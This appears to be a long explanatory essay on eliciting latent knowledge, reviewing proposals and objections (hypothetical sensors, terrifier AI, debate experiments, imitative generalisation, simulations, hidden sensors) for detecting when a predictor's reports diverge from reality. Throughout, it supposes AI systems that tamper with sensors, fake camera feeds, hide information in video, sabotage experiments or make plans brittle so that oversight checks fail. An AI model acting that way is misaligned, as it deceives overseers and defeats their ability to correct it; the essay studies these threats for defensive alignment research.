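A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's prize announcement used a story about two worlds to test whether developers could avoid these problems by wording the description carefully. In one world, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" want to know whether there is one, while in the other they want to know whether they *believe* there is one. People in both worlds are unable to construct a case in which the answers to these two questions differ, so they produce the same training set. The worlds differ only in their science fiction, which describes impossible situations where the two questions have different answers.

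The Center's researchers wanted a reporter to answer correctly in both worlds. One of them agreed that the loss would then have to differ between the worlds, and suggested consistency checks, because people can describe a situation in which a belief about the diamond is false, and say how the answers should relate to other facts, even if they can't stage it. According to another reply, the predictor would already have information about which world it was in, because it could predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about diamonds and sensors.

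A further comment objected to this last step. Suppose someone asks, "The cameras are hacked and the diamond is in the robber's pocket; is it really in the room?" A person will answer "no", and a model can predict this by noticing that the person accepts the premise, without connecting the question to any real diamond. The objection also applies to written cases about the ceiling detector. If the story states that the diamond has gone, a model can get the detector's reading right by repeating the story, so developers learn little about what it will answer when no one has told it where the diamond is.

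### Christiano's two objections

Christiano replied to Maxwell and several others in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. He used the name Predict+ for a model that predicts a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor.

His first objection starts from the training data for Predict+, which developers collect by installing sensors and recording their readings. Every description in training therefore belongs to a real sensor. A capable model can often infer which sensors exist, either from direct observations of them or from information about what the developers have been doing. Given a description of a missing sensor, it may predict the reading *conditional on that description having been entered into the dataset*. Its information rules out such a sensor, so the most likely explanation for the entry is that something odd has happened to the data.

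To see roughly how strong this inference could be, suppose the model's input shows that the vault's ceiling is bare. The model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a hidden detector and a one-in-1,000 chance to a false or experimental record. Given a description of a ceiling detector, such a record is about 1,000 times as likely as a hidden detector. The model will then predict whatever such records usually contain, which might be a blank, random noise, or the reading that the person typing wanted.

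Christiano thinks this is quite plausibly the most natural behaviour for a predictor with an accurate model of the world. To give the intended answer, the model would have to reason about a situation that contradicts what it has learned about the world and is perhaps physically impossible, which no training example required. The worry is more serious for a sensor that people obviously couldn't have built.

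Having the model assume that the sensor exists would not help either. Christiano warns that its predictions might then become extremely strange, because the model has strong evidence that the sensor does not exist. For example, it would have to reconcile the assumption with a camera feed that shows a bare ceiling. It might infer that the feed is fake, and then change its prediction about the diamond for a reason unrelated to the diamond.

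The second objection is that the readings might be useless even if Predict+ works. Christiano imagines an AI that secretly builds many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the vault and replace them with copies that look the same from outside. If someone breaks a fake egg to test it, the machines imitate the crack and quickly produce a yolk. Sufficiently sophisticated machines could reproduce the result of almost any experiment, so no set of sensors would reveal the substitution.

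He considers another version more realistic, in which the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. It is then unclear what a missing sensor "would have shown", because the AI would have found that sensor too, and the correct forecast may be a tampered reading, as with the lit detector on the vault's ceiling. A model that gives this answer has understood the question, and more data of the same kind would not change its answer.

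The tiny machines could fool cameras and microphones, but not a diamond presence sensor whose reading is true by definition, because a fake egg doesn't change whether the diamond is there. However, such a sensor has no physical mechanism for the model to simulate, so the first objection fully applies to it. Maxwell's proposal therefore has to give up either sensors that a model can forecast or sensors that nothing can fool.

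Christiano claims only that these failures are possible. The tiny machines are a problem only if people who study the AI's actions notice nothing suspicious while it builds an army, which is a strict condition. Under the worst-case standard, the proposal's defender must show that this can't happen, but someone deciding whether to use hypothetical sensors next year might reasonably put the burden of proof on the critics.

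### Invented readings for impossible sensors

Maxwell defended the idea in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post. He argued that a model which treats a missing sensor as a mistake would probably fail obviously, for instance by producing static, whereas a human simulator is dangerous because its wrong answers look right. This reply is fair if the model forecasts static, but not if it infers that the person typing the description wanted to see a diamond and forecasts one.

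His main reply was that developers control the training data and can include records that penalise the behaviour Christiano described. In one scheme, a camera turns through a full circle to film the vault. Someone then mounts a microphone on the wall, and the camera films the same circle again while the microphone records its noise. The training example pairs the first film, in which the wall is bare, with the microphone's recording. A model that takes the bare wall to mean no sound will do badly on it.

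A second scheme deals with tampering. A robotic arm damages a microphone so that it can no longer pick up footsteps. Someone replaces it with an identical working one, and a person walks underneath. Developers cut the replacement out of the film and join the recordings from before and after it, with a "tampering active" signal in between. The joined recording contains footsteps that the damaged microphone could not have picked up, so a model that forecasts the damaged microphone's output predicts silence and gets a higher loss.

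This scheme partly meets the second objection, because it rewards a model for reporting what a working sensor would have picked up. The footsteps also come from a real microphone, so nobody had to imagine them. But developers must know when the tampering happened and have an undamaged instrument to substitute. They can meet both conditions for a robotic arm, but not for an attack they would never notice. A model might still extend the rule to such attacks, and Maxwell's examples would give it at least some reason to.

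For sensors that no one could build, Maxwell has the developers write the readings themselves. He gives three examples:

- A "telepathic" sensor hangs above a camera. A person enters a vault containing three boxes, stops to think, and opens box Y. Developers add a reading, timed to the moment before the person moves, which says that the person intends to open box Y.
- An "x-ray vision" sensor can turn in any direction. A person shuffles a deck of cards out of sight, shows the nine of hearts to the camera and lays it face down on the deck. The sensor then turns to the table and reports the nine of hearts.
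- A "nanobot" sensor beeps when a microscopic robot comes within 10 feet. Developers carry out actions that build such robots and bring them near, and write down that the sensor beeps.

In each case, the constructor infers the sensor's reading. The telepathic sensor's reading is inferred from what the person did afterwards, although they might have meant to open box X and changed their mind. The card is easier to check because anyone can turn it over. If the person shuffling has palmed the nine and laid down a different card, a developer who relies on the film will record the wrong card, but turning it over would reveal the error. For the microscopic robots, the developers know the answer because they ran the procedure that builds them, just as the vault's operator knows about a theft after staging it.

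Christiano made much the same comparison in his reply. He wrote that training on invented readings could produce "predictions of whatever process we used to generate that data". He thought that asking what an ideal sensor would show raises the same problem as asking what is really happening, and that the nanobot example resembles the staged thefts he and his colleagues had already considered. The comparison is convincing for the three invented sensors but less so for the spliced microphone, because a working microphone generated the recording of the footsteps.

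Maxwell, crediting Romeo Stevens, also proposed removing all knowledge of some real type of sensor from the model. Developers would then describe the sensor in words and train the model on its actual readings. The sensor would be hypothetical to the model, but the developers would have a real one and wouldn't need to invent anything. Christiano agreed that removing knowledge is a real change to the problem. A model that doesn't know what people can detect can't easily work out where their knowledge stops, so it may have to assume that they know everything and report the truth.

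But he doubted that this would work on an intelligent model. A model that knew much about human civilisation would probably realise that someone could build a microphone. Even if developers removed that knowledge, the model could distinguish a sensor that fits with everything else it knows about physics from an invisible, untouchable camera that doesn't. It might then learn to report faithfully when the sensor is of the first kind and to answer from what people could know when it is of the second.

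Another of Maxwell's suggestions is for developers to ask what image would form if the light passing through a pinhole at a certain point fell on a plane behind it, and what file would result from digitising that image. They would ask this instead of what a certain brand of camera would see from there, and people answer such questions without supposing that the camera exists. This seems a good way to keep a model from drawing conclusions about the dataset, at least for cameras. There is no similar recipe for a diamond presence sensor, because a description of the light reaching a point does not mention diamonds. Maxwell also worried that a model trained this way might copy the flaws in people's thought experiments, or learn that someone had doctored the data, a possibility that experiments can test.

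The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, starts from the same shortage of examples. Bengio would train a "scientist AI" to express hidden causes as statements in ordinary language, rather than fill the gap with invented readings. A neural network would learn to approximate *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*), the probability of a statement *Y* given a context *X* and a dataset *D*, starting from a fairly uninformative prior. Developers would not have to write down what an impossible detector shows, but they would still need the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" to have its ordinary meaning in the model's language, which a diamond presence sensor was meant to ensure.

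### Sensors that someone could build

Another prize recipient wrote a rebuttal to Christiano in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's announcement. A later commenter who builds on the rebuttal thanks a "Yonadav S." for his help, so the author was probably Yonadav Shavit, who received $1,000. He concedes that descriptions of magical sensors would probably lead to odd behaviour. He would instead have a separate AI write step-by-step instructions for building a sensor, then give the predictor a scenario in which someone follows them.

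This largely resolves the first objection. The predictor now forecasts the sensor's construction as it would any other change in the vault, so it no longer receives a description of something it represents as absent.

However, this repair makes the forecast about a slightly different vault. A plan could include a step that calls off the theft whenever new equipment appears. The forecast would then correctly show a sensor and a safe diamond, and the owners would approve the plan. Since nobody would actually build the sensor, the theft would go ahead. Christiano describes a similar difficulty for another strategy. In his extreme example, an AI records a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions in advance and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if its actions don't match, so even a small change to the plan prevents any tampering.

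Shavit argues that developers can check whether a sensor measures what its designer claims by testing each design offline in many specific situations. He considers this a much simpler problem than eliciting latent knowledge in general, and it probably is simpler. If a design passes 1,000 independent tests without an error, developers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3% in situations like the ones they tested. But the testers had to construct those situations, so the tests have the same limits as other constructed cases, and the figure doesn't apply to an attack that relies on an effect the testers don't know about.

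Shavit then argues that the number of possible sensing methods is large but finite. Sensors can only receive signals or also emit them, as in echolocation. They also differ in the strength and wavelength of the signals they detect, and in the density and orientation of their detectors. AI systems could help ensure that the developers' list covers the quantities that matter. Five such properties with ten settings each would give 100,000 designs. Placing each design at 1,000 points in the vault gives 100 million possible readings, and about 5 × 10^15 pairs of readings. Even a finite list may therefore be far too long to search without some guide to where the problems are.

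The guide in Shavit's proposal is an AI he calls the "terrifier". It searches the predictor's network of variables for places to put sensors whose readings would make a person most likely to reject the plan. Because the search uses the predictor's information, it might find the one informative spot among millions. But the terrifier also has an incentive to alarm people without cause, so Shavit requires it to explain in fewer than five pages how the readings fit together, and a committee checks the reasoning.

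A committee would catch many bad arguments, but it would help less with an attack whose explanation needs 50 pages or depends on physics the committee has never learned, because the terrifier would have to leave out the reason for alarm. Another participant suggested a similar idea, in which a reporter changes people's minds by showing them the vault from a well-chosen camera angle. The reply was that a plan that fakes every observation available to people could also fake every observation available to the reporter. This reply does not settle the matter for Shavit's version, because the terrifier reads the predictor's internal state and chooses from sensors that the plan's maker never saw, but it does apply if the plan defeats every sensor on the list.

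Some dangers might not appear in any single sensor reading because they consist of many small facts. For these, Shavit pairs a sensor with an intervention and looks at the response. For example, an innocent bystander walks into the vault and a camera records whether tiny machines vaporise them. The predictor can forecast this easily because people often walk into rooms. In his more exotic example, an all-powerful alien AI appears from nowhere, puts a handful of the machines under an electron microscope and vanishes. This would reveal the machines, but the predictor would have to forecast an event that is impossible according to its model of the world, which brings back the first objection. Shavit calls this part of the reply half-baked.

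Against the second objection, he argues that a small enough sensor would detect an army of tiny machines before they were all active and had destroyed the sensor. The predictor must represent these early stages in some form to forecast what the sensors will show, so the terrifier can look for them in that representation. He asks for a specific example of harm that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect at any scale. This is a good reply to the example of machines that fake an egg. Christiano described the vault after the machines had finished their work, and a further argument is needed to show that they could finish it undetected.

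The Alignment Research Center's contest rules already required entries to handle a case that a tiny sensor would not settle, in which tampering could disconnect the camera and the machinery from the outside world and replace them with a simulation that people find convincing. A sensor that detects the first machine still has to get its reading to the people outside. If the attack begins with the cable, or with the computer that displays the readings, the sensor can work perfectly and nobody will learn what it measured. Developers could read the sensor's own state in the predictor's forecast instead of the display, but they would have to find that state inside the predictor and translate it, which is the problem they started with.

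The commenter who thanked Shavit thought that the rebuttal answered the first objection adequately but relied on too strong an assumption, that a sensor people can understand could verify every important fact. He suggested that a model might learn "shmafe" instead of "safe", where "shmafe" means safe from every attack that people can understand or detect. The two concepts agree in any training data that people could produce, because people can only label a theft they have detected. He concluded that people could never get the model to report which of the two concepts it was using. That conclusion does not follow from the agreement in the data alone, because a network trained on that data could still learn "safe".

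## The reply that constructors can be taught more

A reporter that has learned "shmafe" recognises only the attacks people can understand or detect, so the meaning of "shmafe" changes as people learn. If they learned enough, "safe" and "shmafe" would no longer differ on any attack.

In its strongest form, the reply is that people need to understand only those effects that the predictor models and that could hide a theft. Suppose a constructor learns the transistor physics behind the attack on the camera's memory. The constructor can now stage that attack and label the case "the diamond is gone". Training then penalises a strong human simulator limited to what people understood before the lesson, because it reports that the diamond is safe. A simulator that includes the new physics still fits the data, but it also detects the transistor attack. Once constructors understood all such effects,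 it would hardly matter whether the network had learned to translate or to simulate, because both reporters would give the same answers.

Researchers have proposed three ways for people to learn that much.

### AI assistants that do the science

Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. Human science may be too slow to keep up with a predictor that learns quickly, so AI assistants would do much of the work and explain the results. The assistants might mislead people, and three methods aim to prevent this. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of an AI to answer. A new AI then trains on the combined answers, and the cycle repeats with the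 new AI. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate an AI's work with help from AI systems they trained earlier on easier tasks. All three methods break a task into pieces until a person can check the smallest ones.

Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly report whatever they find. The assistants could then study the vault's memory chips, discover the transistor effect and teach it to the operator, who would build harder cases.

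Christiano and colleagues object that teaching people what the predictor knows may take more resources than training the predictor. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, while people learn through changes that they understand. Nothing guarantees that both processes reach the same knowledge with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They think the second model could easily take far more resources to train. In that case, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks that predict it well, and people might know nothing about those networks except that their predictions were good.

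If the vault is like this, the assistants will run out of budget before they teach people everything the predictor knows. A strong human simulator limited to what people learned will then fit all the labels but miss any attack that depends on the rest of what the predictor knows.

The protein comparison is an intuition, not based on measurements, and it may overstate how much explanation the vault would require. A constructor only needs to understand each way of hiding a theft well enough to stage an example, not to explain every forecast. But people can't pick out the relevant facts before they understand them, so an assistant might have to explain a lot of harmless physics before it reached those facts.

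Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might prove them wrong by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how the proof would go. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of the 197 entries to its contest, describes the human simulator as a model of the limit of a long process, in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps people train the next one. It concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for a network to learn, or might answer every question correctly. Either would rescue the proposal, but the Center says that establishing either would take a new argument.

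### Experiments on judging with AI help

The first proposal assumes that people can learn from AI systems about things they would otherwise get wrong. The best recent evidence for this comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges without expertise in the subject chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

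By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. A judge who believes this will tend to accept the false statement that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
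| Read a debate, then judged the same statements | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then judged a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then combined answers by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the procedure had no effect. The evidence that debate helps is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming, since the five experiments collected 507 human judgements in total, an average of only about 100 each.

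An earlier experiment suggests the same. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, judge factual claims about the disease. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, who argued for a randomly assigned answer, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most damage in the 140 sessions where the judge started with the correct answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges kept their correct answer in only 49.3% of those sessions.

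The comparison between debate and a single adviser may overstate the benefit of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser assigned an answer to defend may be arguing for one it would not endorse, which makes advice look less useful than it could be. This doesn't affect the improvement measured from before a debate to after it.

For constructors, the third row of the table matters more than the first, because they must apply what they learn from a debate to new cases that nobody has debated. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers to related subtopics, but a *p*-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that. Even on the debated statements, the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Labels with that error rate would be far too inaccurate for training a reporter. Developers could discard the doubtful ones, though, since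 judges who were highly confident after a debate were more reliable.

The results for AI judges also matter because AI would do much of the judging if assistants trained further assistants. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In most settings, the weaker models did not gain nearly as much as people did. Adding more AI judges did not help significantly.

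A more basic limit is that Carro and colleagues could score the answers because the truth about supersonic aircraft was already known. The debates taught the judges something that other people understood, much as an operator might tell an observer about software weakness number 9. The transistor attack would require teaching someone a fact that only the AI knew, which the debates didn't do. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed reasoning for testing such methods, describes the usual approach as "sandwiching", in which researchers use models that do better than unassisted people but worse than experts, so that experts can check the outcome. It calls the existing tasks arguably unrepresentative of the hard problems people will need help with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight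 methods in production.

### Searching for better beliefs

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people could use it to improve their own beliefs. This approach is called imitative generalisation, and Christiano and colleagues describe it as even more speculative than using assistants. A computer searches possible changes to people's beliefs about the world for the one that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt the change and use their new beliefs to operate the vault and label the results.

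Let *z* be a proposed change, for example the statement "reading one location in memory over and over can corrupt the locations next to it". Let *x* be what people see at the start of a case and *y* what happens next. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum covers all the training cases. *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the change before they look at the data, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they would give to the actual outcome if they accepted it. No one could evaluate billions of proposals by hand, so networks learn to imitate both judgements.

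The first term lets people's common sense guide the search. Suppose every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with a white lower half" predict the labels equally well. People find the first description far more plausible, so the search selects it, and they can then recognise a husky on grass.

In the vault example, the hope is that the search finds the fact about memory chips using roughly as much compute as training the predictor, without anyone discovering it by experiment. The operator could then stage an attack that uses this fact. A reporter limited to what people could have learned through science would get that case wrong.

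The objection is that the winning *z* might replace people's whole picture of the world instead of adding to it, and the new picture might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". Researchers call this kind of difference between two models' concepts an ontology mismatch. People who adopted the new picture could forecast the video extremely well but couldn't label the case, because they would have no way to say whether the diamond had gone.

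This could happen because the formula's second term depends only on how well the camera's recordings are predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find it so implausible to give up all familiar objects that the first term falls by 10,000 bits. If the replacement improves the prediction of each video frame by a hundredth of a bit, the second term rises by 100,000 bits over 10 million frames, ten times the loss in the first.

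People might instead keep the word "diamond" in the new picture but use it for something else, such as whatever makes the camera record a sparkle. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. People would go on labelling cases with confidence, but after an attack on the camera their labels would be systematically wrong, which favours a bad reporter over an honest one.

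Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules, can illustrate a mismatch between people's model of the world and a predictor's. The imagined people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. They explain what they see with a short list of objects, including one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor considers only individual cells. Each of the people's objects is a particular pattern of cells, so a correct translation exists, but the rules of the grid don't mention these patterns. Someone given only the rules would still have to work out which patterns were the familiar objects.

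Christiano and colleagues think that a mismatch as clean as the one between solid objects and atoms is a useful illustration but not very likely. They also suspect that scientists would do well in such a case, since they are good at working out how small parts make up familiar things. They worry more about networks whose workings are too messy for people to describe at all. They think large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, in which case this objection would matter little in practice.

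People might be able to resolve a mismatch by studying the new model directly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation that we live in. Discovering its rules unaided might take tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might match its parts to everyday things in a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. However, they want a procedure for recognising the right match that works for any model, and they don't have one. Without it, people still have to work out what a model that predicts well implies about the diamond.

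### A series of better evaluators

The third proposal accepts that people will not understand as much as the predictor does, and tries to extrapolate from how their judgements change with more time and help. Let *H*(1) be the judgement of someone who takes a quick look at a case, *H*(2) that of someone with more time or better assistance, and so on. The proposal assumes that the judgements would become correct if the series continued for long enough. Developers train a reporter on *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), where *H*(*N*) is the judgement of the best evaluator they can provide, and hope that it learns to give the answers the series would eventually reach.

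The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter may learn *H*(*M*) instead, where *M* is larger than *N* but the evaluator can still be fooled. Suppose that *H*(*n*) is a team that studies each case for *n* weeks, and that the teams supplying labels can spend at most five. A reporter that has learned *H*(20) will miss an attack that takes 30 weeks to uncover, even though it is better than any of those teams. If *H*(20) is simpler and faster to compute than an honest translation of the predictor's knowledge, nothing in the training favours the honest translation.

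One attempted remedy is to tag each label with its index to show which team produced it. If the one-week team said "safe" and the four-week team said "stolen", the reporter must give each answer under the matching tag. A reporter that always answers as the 20-week team would give the wrong answer under the one-week tag. The tags therefore favour a reporter that learns how the judgement changes with *n*, which developers can then query at a very large *n*.

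Such a reporter may treat a very large *n* as a mistake. The simplest way to match the labels at every index may be to model how the records were produced, then predict what a record with a given tag would contain. Developers who ask for *n* = 10,000 are asking for the judgement of a team that spent about 192 years on one case. No such team exists, so the most likely explanation for the tag is an error. If someone meant to type 10, the reporter should predict the ten-week team's answer. The same problem arose with the hypothetical sensors, when a model received the description of a microphone while its camera showed a bare wall.

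Developers could ask for *n* = 6 instead, which a model would be unlikely to treat as an error. That extrapolation would be safer, but it would gain them only one more week of study. To catch the 30-week attack, they would have to go well beyond the training data, where the tags don't determine what the reporter will do. It might continue the trend correctly, but another reasonable continuation also fits every label.

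### What the cost limit does to the argument

Much of the case against teaching constructors depends on the requirement that an honest reporter add only a little to the resources needed for training. Christiano and colleagues also require the finished system to run about as fast and predict about as well as one without a reporter. Ideally, the extra resources would grow more slowly than those needed for the predictor, making them a smaller share of the total in larger systems.

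Suppose, again with invented figures, that the predictor costs $1 billion to train and that the limit allows 5% more, or $50 million. If explaining everything relevant that the predictor knows would cost $10 billion, and understanding grows in proportion to spending, then people will learn 0.5% of it. The objection to AI-assisted science is only that people might be unable to learn the transistor physics for $50 million, not that they could never learn it.

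That objection disappears if developers can spend the $10 billion and there is an explanation people can follow. Operators could then stage every kind of attack that the predictor would recognise. The series of evaluators would also improve, because developers could pay for the 30-week team instead of extrapolating to it.

In the example, a developer who insists on full understanding pays eleven times as much as one who doesn't. That gap is a good reason to prefer a cheaper method, but it has no bearing on what a reporter can learn from constructed cases. A developer with a large lead, or one whose competitors had to meet the same standard, could reasonably accept a much higher cost.

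The size of the increase depends on how the cost of explanation grows. If it stays at ten times the cost of training, a rich developer might keep paying. If the ratio rises with the square root of the predictor's cost, explanations for a predictor 100 times as expensive would cost 100 times as much as training it, or $10 trillion in the example. The whole objection depends on this ratio, but nobody has measured it for any system.

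Another way to relax the limit is to build less capable systems. Christiano and colleagues attribute this hope to some people who are optimistic about alignment. Developers would train only AI systems whose work can be broken into pieces that people understand, using debate or recursive reward modelling. They would then use those systems to find a better method before building anything stronger. This avoids the gap between people's knowledge and the predictor's rather than closing it, but it works only as long as no one else builds the stronger system first.

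More money helps less with an ontology mismatch. A large, well-funded team could spend years studying the predictor's model and might well find the variables that represent the diamond. But it would still have to distinguish the correct translation from one that merely agrees with everything people already believe.

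## The reply that labels can come from the world instead of a person's judgement

People can still be wrong about whether the diamond has gone, however much they learn. Another reply is to get the label by checking the vault. If someone opens it and finds the pedestal empty, "gone" is the correct label even if nobody can explain how the thief did it.

As with the jammed mechanism, such a label favours the direct translator if the predictor has inferred what happened and nobody could have done so in human terms. Developers would need many such labels, and people's understanding can still influence the labels through how they are collected.

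### Reading the label from a simulation

The Alignment Research Center considered a plan to build many realistic simulations, train a reporter on the true answers read from their records, and hope that it stays honest in the real world.

Christiano describes some toy versions in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In one, a grid contains walls, a diamond, and rocks of different weights and colours. The diamond starts on a pressure plate that measures weight, and two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push objects around, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. The robot can trap the robber, or arrange for diamond-coloured objects to block the cameras and a rock of the right weight to land on the plate. The sensor readings are the same either way, but the program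 keeps track of which object is the diamond.

Another version uses the Game of Life, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) of a 100 by 100 grid. A glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, takes 200 steps to travel from the first sensor to the second. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. Later, two separate gliders might hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. The simulation's record shows whether one glider or two triggered the sensors.

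A programmer has to write the rules of such a world and specify which part of the record counts as the diamond. But a search through the robot's possible actions might find a trick the programmer never imagined, and the label would still be right. This is an advantage over a staged theft, where the operator has to think of the trick.

However, a simulation can only produce what its rules allow. A grid of rocks has no transistors, so no case in it can teach a reporter about the transistor attack. A simulation that accurately modelled every particle might include the attack even if nobody had noticed the effect, but it would need an enormous amount of computation. Christiano expects the toy versions to be easy, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be simpler than the direct translator in such small worlds. Success in them would therefore be weak evidence that the same method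 would work for the vault.

The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers could build a wide enough range of extremely realistic simulations. A predictor trained only on simulations would probably predict the real world less accurately than a competitor's predictor trained on real recordings. If developers train on both, a reporter that is honest about the simulations might not be honest about the real world. The predictor might represent a simulated diamond as one entry in a list and a real diamond in a much messier way, so that a method for translating the first would not work on the second. A reporter that translates when the footage looks simulated, and otherwise answers as a person would, could fit all the labels. It would need two procedures and a way to choose between them, but it might still be simpler than an honest translation of everything the predictor knows about the real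 world.

Better machine learning could make simulations more realistic, because a network can learn to generate convincing video of a vault. But the network has no explicit record of the diamond that developers can look up. They would have to work out from its activations whether the simulated vault still contains the diamond, so they would need an honest reporter for the simulator before they could train one for the predictor.

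### Sensors hidden from the predictor

Developers could install a second set of sensors in the vault, whose readings the predictor never has to forecast, and show the readings from both sets to the people who label the cases. These sensors avoid the problem of realism because they are physically in the vault, whereas developers only describe the sensors in Maxwell's later proposals.

Suppose the transistor attack corrupts the camera's memory while a thief takes the diamond, but a hidden scale under the pedestal shows that the weight has dropped. The person can label the case "gone" without understanding the attack, because they only need to know what a drop in weight means. A reporter that answers as people would from the camera footage gets this case wrong, even if it uses everything people know about cameras.

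In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano objects that the reporter could predict the readings of all the sensors, including the hidden ones, and then answer as a person would after seeing them. He thinks this might take little more computation than the original human simulator. The predictor might detect the scale, or infer from the developers' past behaviour where they are likely to have put one. Even if it is uncertain whether there is a scale, the reporter can predict what one would show and answer as the person would if given that reading.

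This last strategy partly helps the developers, because a reporter that predicts the reading of a scale that isn't there will still detect a missing diamond. If the predictor can't determine which of 20 kinds of sensor the developers have hidden, a reporter that considers all 20 will detect more thefts than a person who sees readings from only one. But an attack that fools all 20 would also fool the reporter, and a planner that searches for plans the reporter approves would tend to find such an attack if one exists.

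The labels therefore still depend on the constructor's understanding of which sensors to use and how to interpret their readings, but the constructor no longer has to understand the attack.

### Experiments after the event

Developers could also investigate after the event, when they can choose a test to suit what they have found. Christiano imagines people who believe the diamond is safe and ask another AI for an experiment that would prove them wrong. The AI might guide them through building an x-ray machine, which shows the room is empty. They would need to understand why an x-ray image is evidence, but not how the diamond disappeared.

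One difficulty is that people have to observe the result. If the first AI has corrupted the instruments that record the experiment, and no available action repairs them, the recorded result will be false too. The AI could also interfere with how people carry out the experiment, or incapacitate them.

Developers could run the experiment with the same sensors and motors that the AI uses to act, so that any sabotage would also handicap the AI. Christiano doubts this would be enough. The AI may have built other tools or copies of itself that it can use instead. It could also make a video look harmless to people while hiding the information it needs in the fine detail. And in some situations it would have reason to tamper even if doing so reduced its own ability to act.

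The other difficulty is that an AI required to find alarming evidence might use an experiment to create some, for instance by breaking a camera and then showing people that it is broken. If it could do this in any vault, people could not use alarming results to tell a robbed vault from a safe one. Allowing only experiments that people understand would involve the same trade-off as in Kumar's proposal, because some tampering would then go undetected.

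Developers might instead hope that revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new evidence of tampering. They would search for the shortest sequence of actions that makes the vault look suspicious, and reject the plan if that sequence is short. To show how this could fail, Christiano supposes that if an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering, undoing and revealing the tampering takes *N* steps.

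| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to reveal it (*N*) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 |

He says that revealing 1,100 steps of tampering takes 100 steps, which is more than it would take to tamper from scratch. By his own formula, the two are equal, because the least possible tampering also takes 100 steps. Revealing the tampering takes longer only if the AI has spent more than 1,100 steps on it. If the comparison is with the simple 200-step attempt he also describes, the threshold is 2,100 steps. The argument still holds because the AI can continue past either threshold.

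Christiano concludes that the vault with the most tampering would look safer than a normal one. This follows only if the earlier tampering also prevents people from creating fresh evidence there in 100 steps. Otherwise, the shortest suspicious sequence would be 100 steps in both vaults and they would look equally safe, so the test would still fail.

If the formula is right, developers could also keep the test reliable by limiting the length of the AI's plans. The AI must do ten steps of work for each extra step needed to reveal the tampering, so a plan limited to 500 steps could make the tampering take at most 40 steps to reveal, well below the 100 needed to fake it. But nobody knows whether real tampering follows anything like this formula.

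### Using visible tampering to find covert tampering

Developers could also examine the plan instead of the vault. A plan that feeds the camera a false picture has to specify that picture somehow. If developers change that part of the plan slightly, the screen might show something physically impossible, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, and anyone could see that the picture was false. They could then label the original plan as tampering too, because it closely resembles the altered one. They could also stop a plan halfway, before the AI has finished hiding the tampering, and run an experiment.

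People would not have to understand the attack. If two plans exploited the same unknown property of transistors, only one of them would have to produce an impossible picture. People would still have to recognise the picture as impossible and decide which plans count as similar.

Christiano objects that an action sequence may be brittle, so that any small change prevents the tampering. His example is an AI with a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. The device checks a hash of the actions, a short code that almost any change to them would alter. Changing action 34,279 might otherwise have put an impossible picture on the screen, but the device disables the AI instead, so no tampering happens.

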